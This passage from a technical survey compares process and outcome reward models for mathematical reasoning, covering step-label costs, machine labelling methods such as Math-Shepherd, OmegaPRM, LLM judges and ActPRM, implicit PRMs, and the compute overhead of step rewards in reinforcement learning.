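Lightman and colleagues attribute the conflict with the DeepMind result to the amount of process supervision. In their small experiment, a reward model trained on a few step-labelled solutions performed about as well as one trained on many outcome-labelled solutions. They argue that DeepMind's experiment, with 1,560 annotated solutions, was in that range, and that with more step labels the PRM would have outperformed the outcome-trained model.

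The idea that a little process supervision matched a lot of outcome supervision is plausible, but it doesn't fully fit DeepMind's design, because a PRM that starts from an ORM has had both. The added step labels may have done so little because there were too few of them, as Lightman and colleagues propose. The ORM may also have left them little to add, since it already agreed with 85% of the human step labels on easy arithmetic. MATH solutions are longer and more often wrong, which makes errors harder to locate from outcomes alone. To separate these explanations, someone would need to label hundreds of thousands of GSM8K steps by hand and repeat DeepMind's experiment, which nobody has done.

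The reconciliation also concerns the number of labelled solutions rather than their cost. It predicts that a PRM outperforms an outcome reward model if both datasets grow at the same rate, but a developer with an answer key can grow the outcome dataset much faster.

Lightman and colleagues' claim of a negative alignment tax has the same weakness. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work, limits the claim to "at least in the math domain". The tax was negative in accuracy at equal numbers of labelled solutions but positive in money, because the MATH problems came with answers and OpenAI paid for about a million step labels that an ORM didn't need. A developer who needs higher accuracy than any ORM can reach may gladly pay this, but one whose ORM is already good enough would be paying only for the safety benefit.

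The claim is stronger for tasks without an answer key, where both kinds of label take about the same work. The small experiment imitates this case by using the large PRM to judge outcomes, and step labels still gave better results. But it used mathematics problems, so it doesn't show whether people could label steps reliably in a field where even final results are hard to judge.

Of these two experiments, only DeepMind's provides evidence about a trained policy. Policies trained with the PRM and the ORM had final-answer errors of 12.9% and 12.7%, respectively, and similar trace errors, so annotating 1,560 solutions produced no measurable improvement. The safety benefit came from using either reward model instead of rewarding final answers directly.

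### Later comparisons

More recent studies have controlled for the underlying model, but none of those below matched the money spent on labels. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained ORMs and PRMs from the same starting models. In mathematics, where both were trained on PRM800K's human-labelled solutions, the PRM chose better solutions than the ORM, and the smaller ORM did worse than majority voting. This agrees with OpenAI's result, but the ORM may have been at a disadvantage because most of the solutions in PRM800K are wrong.

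They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions in 14 fields, including law and health, where the PRM lost its advantage and performed about as well as the ORM. The best reward model was a generative ORM, which writes out a check of the solution before judging the final answer. It took about 0.057 seconds per solution, compared with 0.0005 seconds for an ordinary ORM or PRM.

This experiment changed both the subject matter and the source of the step labels. A language model judged the steps because human labels would have been expensive in so many fields. When Lee and colleagues randomly reversed some of the human labels in PRM800K, the ordinary PRM's performance fell sharply. Poor labels could therefore explain much of the tie, and a PRM trained on expert labels in law or medicine might still do better.

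The PRMs also do worse on longer solutions. A PRM that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and rejects a solution if it rejects any step, would reject about 10% of correct five-step solutions and 55% of correct forty-step ones. Relatedly, Lee and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions a PRM's expected squared error, on a logarithmic scale, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's stays within a fixed limit.

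They also found that PRMs do especially badly on solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, which make up 15.3% of ProcessBench. Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. If the model later corrected its mistake, the PRM has rejected a good solution. But if the model reached the answer by luck, the PRM has correctly flagged an error, and a score based on final answers penalizes it for this.

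How step scores are combined can matter more than the kind of supervision. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja et al., 2025) compared reward models on tasks that require several tools, such as a search engine and a calculator, using training labels from GPT-4o. The PRM did better than the ORM with 10%, 25%, 50% and all of the training data. With all of it, the PRM chose a correct solution 42.65% of the time and the ORM 23.89%. When a fine-tuned model wrote the solutions, the PRM reached 60.25%, about 11 points ahead of the ORM.

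But this PRM rated a whole solution by its highest-scoring step. Rating it by the lowest score, the average or the product gave between 23% and 26% on the fine-tuned model's solutions, far below the ORM. Nath and colleagues compared these rules on the same benchmark they used for the final result, which probably overstates the PRM's performance. They explain that the highest score tends to fall on a late step, which is a better sign of overall success. *SPARE* (2025) similarly found that PRMs sometimes did worse than ORMs with the lowest score or the product, and did best with the last step's score. In these two cases, the PRM worked best when used somewhat like an ORM. The choice hardly mattered for Lightman and colleagues, whose four scoring rules all gave between 77.4% and 78.2%.

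Fan and colleagues question whether finding errors requires step labels. Their reward model, TIPS, reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. Training with GRPO rewards only that last prediction. Checking the steps carefully helps the model predict the outcome, so the training also improves its step labels. Training on 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions raised its ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2.

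A PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K scored 56.5 on the same test. This is a poor comparison of labels, because that PRM used an older model and gave scores without written reasoning, and the model behind TIPS beat it before any training. The 25-point rise is better evidence because it came from outcome labels alone. The written reasoning was essential, since in a test with a related model, training raised the score by 13.9 points with it and 0.7 points without it.

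The method barely improved the choice among eight solutions, from 72.8% to 73.3%. With one weaker model, outcome predictions kept improving while step labels got worse, which suggests that the model had learned a shortcut for predicting outcomes. On recorded runs of AI agents, the same 4-billion-parameter model found the first error in 49.1% of runs, up only from 43.7%. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, and then there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

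A developer can also buy some step labels and fill in the rest with outcome labels. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, trained a PRM on 20% of PRM800K and added three outcome-labelled solutions for every step-labelled one. For each step *t*, the PRM estimates the probability α that the step breaks a valid solution and the probability β that it repairs a faulty one. The probability *p* that the solution is valid so far is then

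$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\beta_t$$

Suppose the PRM gives the baker's three lines break probabilities of 0.02, 0.95 and 0.05, and gives the last two lines repair probabilities of 0.10 and 0.05. Then *p* starts at 1 and becomes 0.98, 0.05 and 0.10 after the three lines. Step labels train each of these values directly. An outcome label of "wrong" directly trains only the last value, but it also adjusts all the earlier estimates because the last value depends on them.

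Gan and colleagues report that their PRM improves on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an established PRM, by an average of 5.6% when guiding a search through partial solutions and 2.1% in reinforcement learning. Their PRM starts from a newer model, which may explain part of the gain. At the prices in the costed example, a fifth of the step labels would cost about $81,000, compared with $407,000 for all of them.

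## Producing step labels by machine

In the costed example, human step labels came to about $4 per solution. A developer can get machine labels for a few cents by sampling continuations or by having a language model check the steps. Machine labels contain more mistakes than human labels, and the kinds of mistakes tend to differ between the two methods.

### Continuations from every step

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used Monte Carlo sampling to label steps for training a process reward model (PRM). The method needs a problem with a known answer, a solution divided into steps, and a completer, which is a language model that writes several continuations after each step. A step's soft label is its Monte Carlo step reward, the share of continuations that reach the known answer. Its hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches that answer and 0 otherwise.

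Suppose the completer writes eight continuations after the baker's first line, "4 × 12 = 48", and six of them reach the right answer. The soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. If all eight continuations from the faulty second line build on the wrong number, they all fail and both labels are 0. But if the completer corrects the subtraction in one of them, the faulty line gets a hard label of 1. The opposite mistake is common on hard problems, where a correct step gets 0 because the completer can't solve the rest.

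Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems this way, with eight continuations per step. To test the labels, they annotated 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations, 86% of the hard labels were correct. More continuations made the hard labels less accurate, because each one is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step.

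The resulting PRM chose better MATH solutions than an ORM did, and better ones than a PRM trained on PRM800K. Wang and colleagues point out that their dataset was four times as large as PRM800K, and that PRM800K's solutions came from GPT-4 while the test solutions came from open models. They also used the PRM's scores to train a 7-billion-parameter policy, which reached 33.0% on MATH, compared with 31.3% for the same policy trained on ORM scores. This comparison doesn't count the compute used to produce the step labels.

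That compute is large. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, which introduced a method called ActPRM, estimates it from about a million solutions by Qwen models. These averaged 8.845 steps and 625 tokens. A continuation only has to write the rest of the solution, which is about half of it on average, so eight continuations per step take

$$8.845 \times 8 \times \frac{625}{2} \approx 22{,}100 \text{ tokens per solution.}$$

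Labeling a solution this way takes about 35 times as many tokens as the solution itself. At the price assumed earlier, $2 for 1,000 generated solutions, the labels cost about 7 cents per solution. A dataset the size of PRM800K would cost about $7,200 instead of $407,000.

### Binary search for the first error

A PRM needs labels only up to the first wrong step, so many of those continuations are unnecessary. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents OmegaPRM, which looks for that step by binary search. It takes a solution with a wrong answer and samples continuations from the midpoint. If any of them succeeds, the first half counts as correct and the search moves to the second half. If none does, the error is probably in the first half. The search keeps halving the remaining part until one step is left.

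With *k* continuations at each point and *M* steps, labelling every step takes *kM* continuations, while binary search takes about *k* log₂ *M*. With eight continuations at each point and 16 steps, binary search takes about 32 continuations instead of 128. For the average solution in the ActPRM estimate, it would take about 7,900 tokens instead of 22,100.

OmegaPRM also saves its continuations in a tree and runs new searches on those that ended in a wrong answer. It prioritises those that branch off where most attempts succeed, because the model should have been able to avoid the mistake. This resembles OpenAI's preference for convincing solutions with wrong answers. With the same compute, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, compared with 200,000 from labelling every step.

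Binary search alone saves only a factor of four on a 16-step solution, so most of the gain probably comes from reusing continuations. This reuse makes the 75-fold figure less impressive than it sounds, because the 15 million labels come from overlapping solutions to at most 12,000 problems and carry much less information than the same number of labels on unrelated solutions. Luo and colleagues trained on a random tenth of the labels.

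The search is also fragile, because each decision depends on the one before. If all eight continuations from a correct midpoint happen to fail, the search moves to the first half and reports an error where there is none. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by removing problems that were too hard or too easy for the model. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) shortens the search further. In 22,000 wrong solutions, the position of the first error was strongly related to the problem's difficulty, so the paper's method starts the search near the expected position instead of at the midpoint.

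Luo and colleagues tested their PRM by using its scores to weight a vote among 64 solutions from Gemini Pro. Accuracy on MATH was 69.4%, compared with 67.6% with a PRM trained on PRM800K and 67.2% with unweighted voting.

### A language model as judge

A judge reads the problem and the solution, checks one paragraph at a time, and stops at the first error. It doesn't need a known answer or any continuations. In the ActPRM estimate, QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, wrote an average of 1,920 tokens per judgment. That is less than a tenth of the tokens that continuations take.

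The saving in compute may be smaller, since a large model uses more compute per token than a small one. If compute per token is proportional to the number of parameters, one judgment by QwQ-32B takes about 40% as much compute as Monte Carlo labels from a 7-billion-parameter completer, and about 4% as much as labels from a 72-billion-parameter completer.

| Method | Known answer needed | Tokens per solution | Typical mistake |
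|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations from every step | Yes | 22,100 | Rejects correct steps on hard problems and accepts wrong steps that a continuation repairs |
| Binary search | Yes | About 7,900 | Looks for the error in the wrong half |
| One judgment by QwQ-32B | No | 1,920 | Misses errors that the judge can't recognise |
| Continuations and a judge, keeping only agreements | Yes | 24,000 | Loses many usable solutions |

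All of these methods can return the position of the first wrong step, and a PRM can learn from that alone. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) gives the usual training objective. If the PRM gives step *t* a probability $r_t$ of being correct, then the probability that the first error is at step *j* is

$$p(j) = (1-r_j)\prod_{t<j} r_t$$

Training raises this probability for the labelled position. In the baker's problem, a PRM that scores the first two lines 0.98 and 0.05 gives the true position a probability of 0.98 × (1 − 0.05), or about 0.93. If a label wrongly places the error on the first line, training lowers that line's score and the PRM learns to reject correct arithmetic.

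### ProcessBench and the Qwen study

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang et al., 2024), the benchmark used to compare several PRMs in the previous section, measures how well a model locates errors. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise marked the earliest error in each solution, and the researchers kept a solution only if three of at most five annotators agreed. They discarded about 30% of the original solutions during annotation, so the benchmark probably contains clearer cases than a developer would meet in practice.

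The score for each problem set, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of faulty solutions in which the model finds the first error and the share of sound solutions that it accepts. F1 is low if either share is low. One PRM accepted 95% of the sound Omni-MATH solutions but found the first error in only 4% of the faulty ones, which gives an F1 of 7.7. The overall score is the average F1 over the four problem sets.

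In *ProcessBench*, errors in the reasoning steps became more common as problems got harder. They appeared in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions with a correct answer and in 51.8% of such solutions from Omni-MATH.

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen group used the benchmark to compare sources of step labels. They labelled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with continuations and once with a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. They trained four PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model: one on each of these two sets of labels, one on Math-Shepherd's data and one on PRM800K. They also used each PRM to choose among eight solutions to each problem in seven problem sets.

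| Source of the step labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge (Qwen's data) | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because only their labels differ. The judge's labels gave the better ProcessBench score and, in the ActPRM estimate, take far fewer tokens to produce. The human labels, from PRM800K, did best of all with the least data, even though they cover only MATH problems.

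The two PRMs trained on Qwen's data also made different mistakes. On Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on continuation labels accepted only 54% of the sound solutions, as one would expect if the completer often failed after correct steps. The PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted 95% but found only 22% of the first errors. The completer can't fully explain this difference, because the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's continuation labels was also very lenient.

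Training on continuation labels from Qwen's data gave the best results for choosing solutions, and training on human labels gave worse results, but no PRM in the table beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues argue that best-of-N selection penalises a PRM for rejecting solutions with trace errors. On ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a wrong step, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data found 3.8% of the errors, and the one trained on PRM800K found 38.2%. Continuation labels may therefore be good enough for a developer who only wants right answers, but they are a poor choice for removing trace errors.

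### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two machine methods, keeping a solution only if both located the first error at the same step. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed. A PRM trained on these did much better on ProcessBench than one trained on all the continuation labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels.

The filter uses many tokens because both methods have to label every solution. By the ActPRM arithmetic, they use about 24,000 tokens per solution, or 60,000 for each one that passes. The judge alone gave a similar score with 1,920 tokens per solution, so in this experiment the filter reduced the amount of training data but not the compute needed for labelling.

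In a larger run, the filter kept half of 3 million samples. The resulting 7-billion-parameter PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and 67.6% in best-of-8 selection, slightly ahead of majority voting. The 72-billion-parameter version scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and 69.3% in best-of-8 selection. An ORM of the same size did almost as well in selection, at 68.9%, but scored only 38.9 on ProcessBench. The researchers didn't match the two models' training data, but the result again suggests that step labels help much more with finding errors than with choosing answers.

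The studies disagree about whether hard or soft labels work better. Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference. In a small test by Luo and colleagues, PRMs trained on soft labels classified 70.1% of steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for those trained on hard labels. Zhang and colleagues found little difference before filtering but a clear advantage for hard labels afterwards. They argue that soft labels below 1 on correct steps train the PRM to score correct work too low. Noise in the unfiltered labels may have hidden this effect.

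### Why continuation labels are noisy

Math-Shepherd's labels were right for 86% of steps, but accuracy was much lower in later measurements. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K's test set. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 67% across seven completers from the Qwen2.5 family. Larger completers didn't reliably produce better labels. A general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached 67%.

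The difference from Math-Shepherd has at least two likely causes. The 86% came from school arithmetic, where a completer usually succeeds after a correct step. Newer models are also better at correcting themselves, so they more often reach the right answer after a wrong step. A stronger completer therefore labels fewer correct steps as wrong, but more wrong steps as correct.

Xie and colleagues reduce the noise in two stages. First, a language model judge reads the continuations that reached the right answer and checks whether they got there by correcting the step being labeled. Those that did count as failures for that step. With a 7-billion-parameter general-purpose completer and a 14-billion-parameter judge, this raised label accuracy from 61% to 71%. Then they train a PRM on the corrected labels, replace any label that differs strongly from the PRM's score, and train again. This second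 stage can repair the labels of correct steps from which the completer failed to reach the right answer, which the judge can't easily identify.

On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on the original labels scored 30.4. Correcting the labels raised this to 44.3, and the repeated training raised it to 57.4, about the same as a PRM trained on PRM800K. In best-of-8 selection, the final PRM reached 75.9% and majority voting 75.8%. Besides the compute to generate continuations, the correction needs a judge to read the successful ones. Since a good judge could label the original solution directly, the method seems most useful to a developer who already has a large set of continuations.

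Noise also wastes compute after training. Some systems search by extending several partial solutions and keeping those with the highest PRM scores. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) describes how noisy scores can make the search keep dead ends and drop promising solutions, especially late in a solution. Choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to favor those that are too high by mistake.

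### ActPRM: judging only the uncertain solutions

ActPRM uses a judge but sends it only the solutions on which the PRM is unsure. The PRM has several output layers, or heads, on top of one shared model. Each head scores every step, and a step counts as uncertain in either of two cases:

- **The average score is indecisive.** It lies between 0.05 and 0.95.
- **The heads disagree.** The standard deviation of their scores is above 0.005.

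The judge receives a solution if any step up to and including the first predicted error is uncertain. Suppose the heads agree closely, and their average scores for the baker's three lines are 0.98, 0.04 and 0.60. The PRM predicts with high confidence that the first line is right and the second is wrong. The third score is uncertain, but it comes after the predicted error, so the solution doesn't go to the judge and the PRM doesn't train on it.

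The pool test used 100,000 solutions, each to a different NuminaMath problem, with labels from QwQ-32B. Training on all of them gave an F1 of 67.3. With half the labels, ActPRM matched that score and beat random selection by 3.3 points. With 62.5% of the labels, it reached 68.0. The researchers chose the two thresholds by comparing ProcessBench scores, which may inflate the result, but most of the other settings they tried also beat random selection.

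The researchers then applied the rule to 1,061,763 new solutions. The PRM was confident about 47% of them, and QwQ-32B labelled the other 563,030. After training on these, the PRM scored 75.0. To check that the selection had helped, they trained one PRM on 256,000 of the selected solutions and another on 256,000 drawn at random from the whole pool. The first PRM scored consistently higher. Its training loss was also higher, which suggests that the selected solutions were harder.

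The 47% saving applies only to judging. ActPRM has to generate all the solutions, at 625 tokens each, before it can discard any. Including those tokens reduces the saving on the million solutions to about 35%. The PRM also has to score every solution, although this takes little compute compared with writing a judgment.

ActPRM used about 1.2 billion judge tokens. Its developers estimate that labelling the data for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B took about 20.7 billion, so ActPRM scored slightly higher with 6% of the tokens. Nearly all of this difference comes from not generating continuations. The estimate for Qwen's PRM assumes 860,000 labelled solutions and may be too low. Xie and colleagues list 1.5 million training samples for that PRM, which matches the larger run, where 3 million solutions were labelled before filtering. Labelling all 3 million would have taken about 72 billion tokens.

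### What the ProcessBench scores can and cannot compare

The 2025 scores were 28.9 for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels, 56.5 for one trained on PRM800K and 75.0 for ActPRM. All three started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, but their training data differ in more than the labels, so the scores don't show that QwQ-32B labels steps better than people do.

PRM800K covers at most 12,000 problems, all from MATH, while the pool test covered 100,000. A PRM trained on 100,000 solutions from the pool test scored 67.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 57.5 for one trained on several hundred thousand samples from PRM800K. The extra heads don't explain the gap, because a PRM with the same design scored only 56.0 when trained on PRM800K. The ActPRM paper concludes that the variety of problems matters more than the number of labels. The source of the solutions may also matter, because GPT-4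 wrote those in PRM800K, while Qwen models wrote ActPRM's training solutions and many of the test solutions in ProcessBench.

A fair test would have people and QwQ-32B label the same solutions. Even if the human labels were better, the machine labels might still be better value, because a developer can afford them for many more problems.

The judges scored higher than the PRMs that learned from them, with QwQ-32B at 81.6 and OpenAI's o1-mini at 87.9. A trained PRM is still useful because it scores a solution in one pass, while QwQ-32B writes almost 2,000 tokens. Judges have improved a great deal since these 2025 results, so a current model should produce better labels.

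Scores for trained reward models have also risen. TIPS, the 2026 reward model that writes out its checks and learns from final answers, reached 85.2 with 4 billion parameters. PRMs that give scores without written reasoning have improved more slowly. In a September 2026 comparison by Gan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM still had the best overall score, although their own PRM beat it on the MATH problems. They conclude that step labels remain particularly important for locating errors.

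### Step scores from outcome labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, showed how to get step scores without labelling any steps. Their implicit PRM uses two language models, a trained model $\pi_\theta$ and a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward for a whole solution *y* compares the probabilities that the two models give it:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

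The constant β sets the scale of the reward. Training raises this reward for solutions with the right answer and lowers it for the others, so training needs only outcome labels.

A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which can stop after any step. Adding up the tokens through step *t* gives a score for the partial solution:

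$$q_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}$$

The reward for step *t* is $q_t - q_{t-1}$, the part of $q_t$ that comes from that step's own tokens. Suppose the trained model gives the baker's first line twice the reference model's probability and the second line a tenth of the reference model's probability. With β = 0.05, as in the experiments, the step rewards are 0.05 × log 2 = +0.03 and 0.05 × log 0.1 = −0.12.

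These partial scores are related to the continuations in Math-Shepherd. Let *z* be a continuation that the reference model might write after step *t*. Averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over all possible continuations gives

$$\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})\,\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})\,\pi_\theta(z \mid y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid y_{\le t})} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})} = e^{q_t/\beta}$$

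The reference probabilities of *z* cancel, and the trained model's probabilities for all continuations add up to 1. So $q_t$ is a kind of average of the final reward over every continuation, and computing it requires no sampling. As β grows, $q_t$ approaches the ordinary average, which corresponds to a soft label. As β shrinks, it approaches the reward of the best continuation, which corresponds to a hard label.

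The proof relates the partial scores only to the model's own final reward, so it holds for any two language models, even untrained ones. Whether that reward reflects correctness depends on training, which uses only outcome labels for complete solutions.

The method worked well for choosing solutions. Yuan and colleagues trained several versions on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each and compared them with their own reproduction of Math-Shepherd on the same data. On test solutions written by three models, the best version averaged 50.4% and Math-Shepherd 47.8%. A version trained on individual solutions instead of pairs averaged 48.4%, and its data collection and training took 38.8 times less computation than Math-Shepherd's. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no gain, though Yuan and colleagues caution that noise in those labels may be the reason.

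"Free" means that step labels add no extra expense. The developer still has to generate the solutions, obtain known answers and train the reward model. Scoring also takes two models instead of one. In best-of-N selection, the implicit PRM raised total GPU time by 41% compared with an ordinary PRM when an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, and by 10% when a 70-billion-parameter model did, because generation then took up more of the time. Dropping the reference model after training avoids this extra time, and in these tests it hardly affected accuracy.

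The implicit PRM is much weaker at locating errors. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of EurusPRM, an implicit PRM from the developers of PRIME, a method that keeps updating such a model while the policy trains. The two versions scored 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench and accepted fewer than half of the sound solutions even on GSM8K. A step can make the right answer less likely without being wrong, and the trained model may also lower the probability of a phrase because it appears more often in failed solutions. Either effect would produce false alarms when a developer treats a low score as an error.

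*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses outcome labels more directly. It labels every step "right" if the final answer is right and "wrong" if it isn't, so the baker's correct first line gets the label "wrong". To limit the harm from such mislabelling, the PRM divides its prediction between "right", "wrong" and a neutral buffer. During training, the buffer counts towards the step's label at randomly chosen times, which lets the PRM leave doubtful steps undecided. If the buffer always counted, the PRM could put its whole prediction there and learn nothing. The last step has no buffer and gets more weight because it is most closely tied to the final answer.

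FreePRM, trained on Math-Shepherd's solutions without their step labels, scored 53.0 on ProcessBench, while a PRM trained with those labels scored 28.9. In a test with a fifth of the data, FreePRM scored 28.5 without either the random buffer or the extra weight on the last step. The random buffer raised this to 34.3, and the extra weight raised it to 49.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving more weight to the last step, the only one where an outcome label is usually reliable.

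FreePRM's result may not be stable. Its score fell from 49.1 with a fifth of the data to 41.7 with two fifths, then rose to 53.0 with all of it. Gan and colleagues found that a PRM trained on pseudo-labels had a very low F1.

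## The cost of scoring steps during reinforcement learning

A developer who uses step rewards in reinforcement learning has to score new rollouts at every update. This can take anywhere from a few percent to several times the compute of the update itself, depending on what does the scoring.

### Where the time goes in one update

An update has four stages. The policy generates rollouts, a program or a model scores them, the algorithm turns the scores into advantages, and the training software changes the policy's weights. Generation usually takes longest, and computing the advantages takes almost no time.

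*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports how long these stages took for PRIME, which updates an implicit PRM while the policy trains. The measurements used a 7-billion-parameter policy, eight GPUs, and four rollouts for each of 256 problems.

| Stage | Outcome reward only | PRIME |
|---|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 282.4 s | 281.7 s |
| Updating the policy | 157.9 s | 156.6 s |
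| Updating the PRM | 0 s | 150.9 s |
| Everything else | 90.4 s | 91.1 s |
| Total | 530.7 s | 680.3 s |

PRIME's updates took 28% longer by these timings, although the paper's text gives 24%. The PRM accounts for almost all of the difference.

A scorer also needs memory. A 7-billion-parameter PRM stored at 16 bits per parameter takes about 14 GB. Training it with a standard optimiser takes roughly 112 GB, because the optimiser keeps several extra numbers for each parameter. PRIME's software avoids raising peak GPU memory by moving the other models to ordinary memory while the PRM trains.

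Scoring steps also adds waiting time. In a simple training loop, the policy can't update until the last score arrives, so one slow scorer can leave every GPU idle.

### Four ways to score the steps

The four main designs add different work to an update. Their overheads come from different experiments, so the table gives only a rough ranking.

| Design | Extra work at each update | Extra time per update |
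|---|---|---|
| Fixed PRM | One pass over each rollout | Up to about 9% (estimate) |
| PRM retrained with the policy | Scoring passes and a weight update for the PRM | 18% to 28% |
| Language model as judge | Reading each rollout and writing a judgment | About 13% in one agent experiment, far more with long judgments |
| Continuations | Several completions from each step | About 300% in one experiment |

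**A fixed PRM** should need the least computation of these. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it. If the PRM in Cui and colleagues' experiment had scored the rollouts without training on them, it would therefore have taken at most about 50 seconds per update, or 9% of the outcome-only time.

That estimate assumes that the PRM and the policy are the same size. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) used a 7-billion-parameter PRM to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Reading a rollout with that PRM takes about one and a half times as much computation as training the policy on it. *VeriGate* reduces this work by using the PRM only when every rollout for a problem is wrong and GRPO therefore has nothing to learn from. Before training, this was true of 45.6% of problems in MATH and 82.9% in DAPO-MATH, a harder collection. At those rates, the method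 would skip more than half of the scoring on MATH but less than a fifth on DAPO-MATH.

**PRIME** starts the policy and the PRM from the same language model. At each update, a program checks the final answers, and PRIME drops problems that are too easy or too hard for the current policy. The PRM then scores every token by comparing its probability with a reference model's, as described in the previous section. The answer checks also provide the PRM's training labels, so PRIME needs no step labels or extra rollouts.

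PRIME adds the token rewards to the outcome reward. If $r_u^i$ is the reward for token *u* of rollout *i*, $R^i$ is the outcome reward and *K* is the number of rollouts, the advantage at token *t* is

$$A_t^i = \sum_{u \ge t}(r_u^i-b^i) + R^i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R^j$$

Here $b^i$ is the average token reward in the other rollouts, and later rewards are not discounted. Suppose one of four rollouts solves the baker's problem. The outcome part is then +1 for the correct rollout and −0.33 for each of the others. Treat each line of the faulty solution as one token, with rewards of +0.03, −0.12 and 0, and let $b^i$ be 0. The three lines get advantages of −0.42, −0.45 and −0.33. The line with the bad subtraction gets the largest penalty, but most of each penalty still comes from the outcome reward.

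Cui and colleagues found several ways to keep the PRM cheap:

- **Scoring only once.** Updating the PRM first and then scoring the rollouts again made it more accurate, but hardly changed the policy's training reward.
- **Reusing the policy's probabilities.** The policy's own earlier probabilities can replace those of a separate reference model, with similar results.
- **Choosing a smaller PRM.** With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PRMs of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters led to average accuracies of 32.0%, 32.6% and 31.8%.
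- **Dropping the value model.** PPO's value model brought no benefit in their tests, so removing it can pay for some or all of the PRM.

The cost of **a judge** is harder to estimate because it depends on how much the judge writes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested one on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Their judge reads each finished run once and marks which subgoals each step achieved, broke or repaired. A fixed formula then turns these marks into step rewards.

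An update to a policy with 1.5 billion parameters took 340 to 420 seconds, compared with 270 to 400 seconds for the baseline. The midpoints differ by about 13%, but the ranges overlap. Chen and colleagues caution that these times are not a controlled speed test, because the two training runs shared a host and the judge's online service was also handling about nine other runs.

In this experiment, the judge read only failed runs, so the number of calls fell from about 116 to 14 per update, out of 128 runs, as the policy improved. Chen and colleagues put the price at roughly $0.20 per update, or $40 for 200 updates. That estimate assumes the judge reads all 128 runs every time, so reading only the failures should cost less.

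Waiting for an online judge can add more delay than the judging itself. An earlier experiment took 1,259 seconds per update when the online service was congested. Chen and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate the online one and ran it on their own GPU. The local judge saved little time in normal conditions, with updates taking 506 seconds instead of 512, but it removed the fee per call and the service's rate limit. A developer could also hide much of the delay by judging one batch while the policy generates the next.

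These overheads are low partly because the judge generated only 110 to 1,200 tokens per run, with its reasoning mode turned off. In an early experiment with reasoning on and a limit of 4,000 tokens, it reached the limit before finishing on 17% of runs, and on up to 47% of the longest ones.

A judge that reasons at length about a short solution uses much more computation. QwQ-32B, the judge in the earlier labelling estimate, wrote 1,920 tokens per solution, while the solutions averaged 625 tokens. If computation per token is proportional to model size, judging the rollouts of a 7-billion-parameter policy this way would take about 14 times as much computation as generating them. The longer judgments may be more useful, though. In *ScalePRM* (2025), a reward model that wrote out its checks trained a better policy than one that judged the steps directly.

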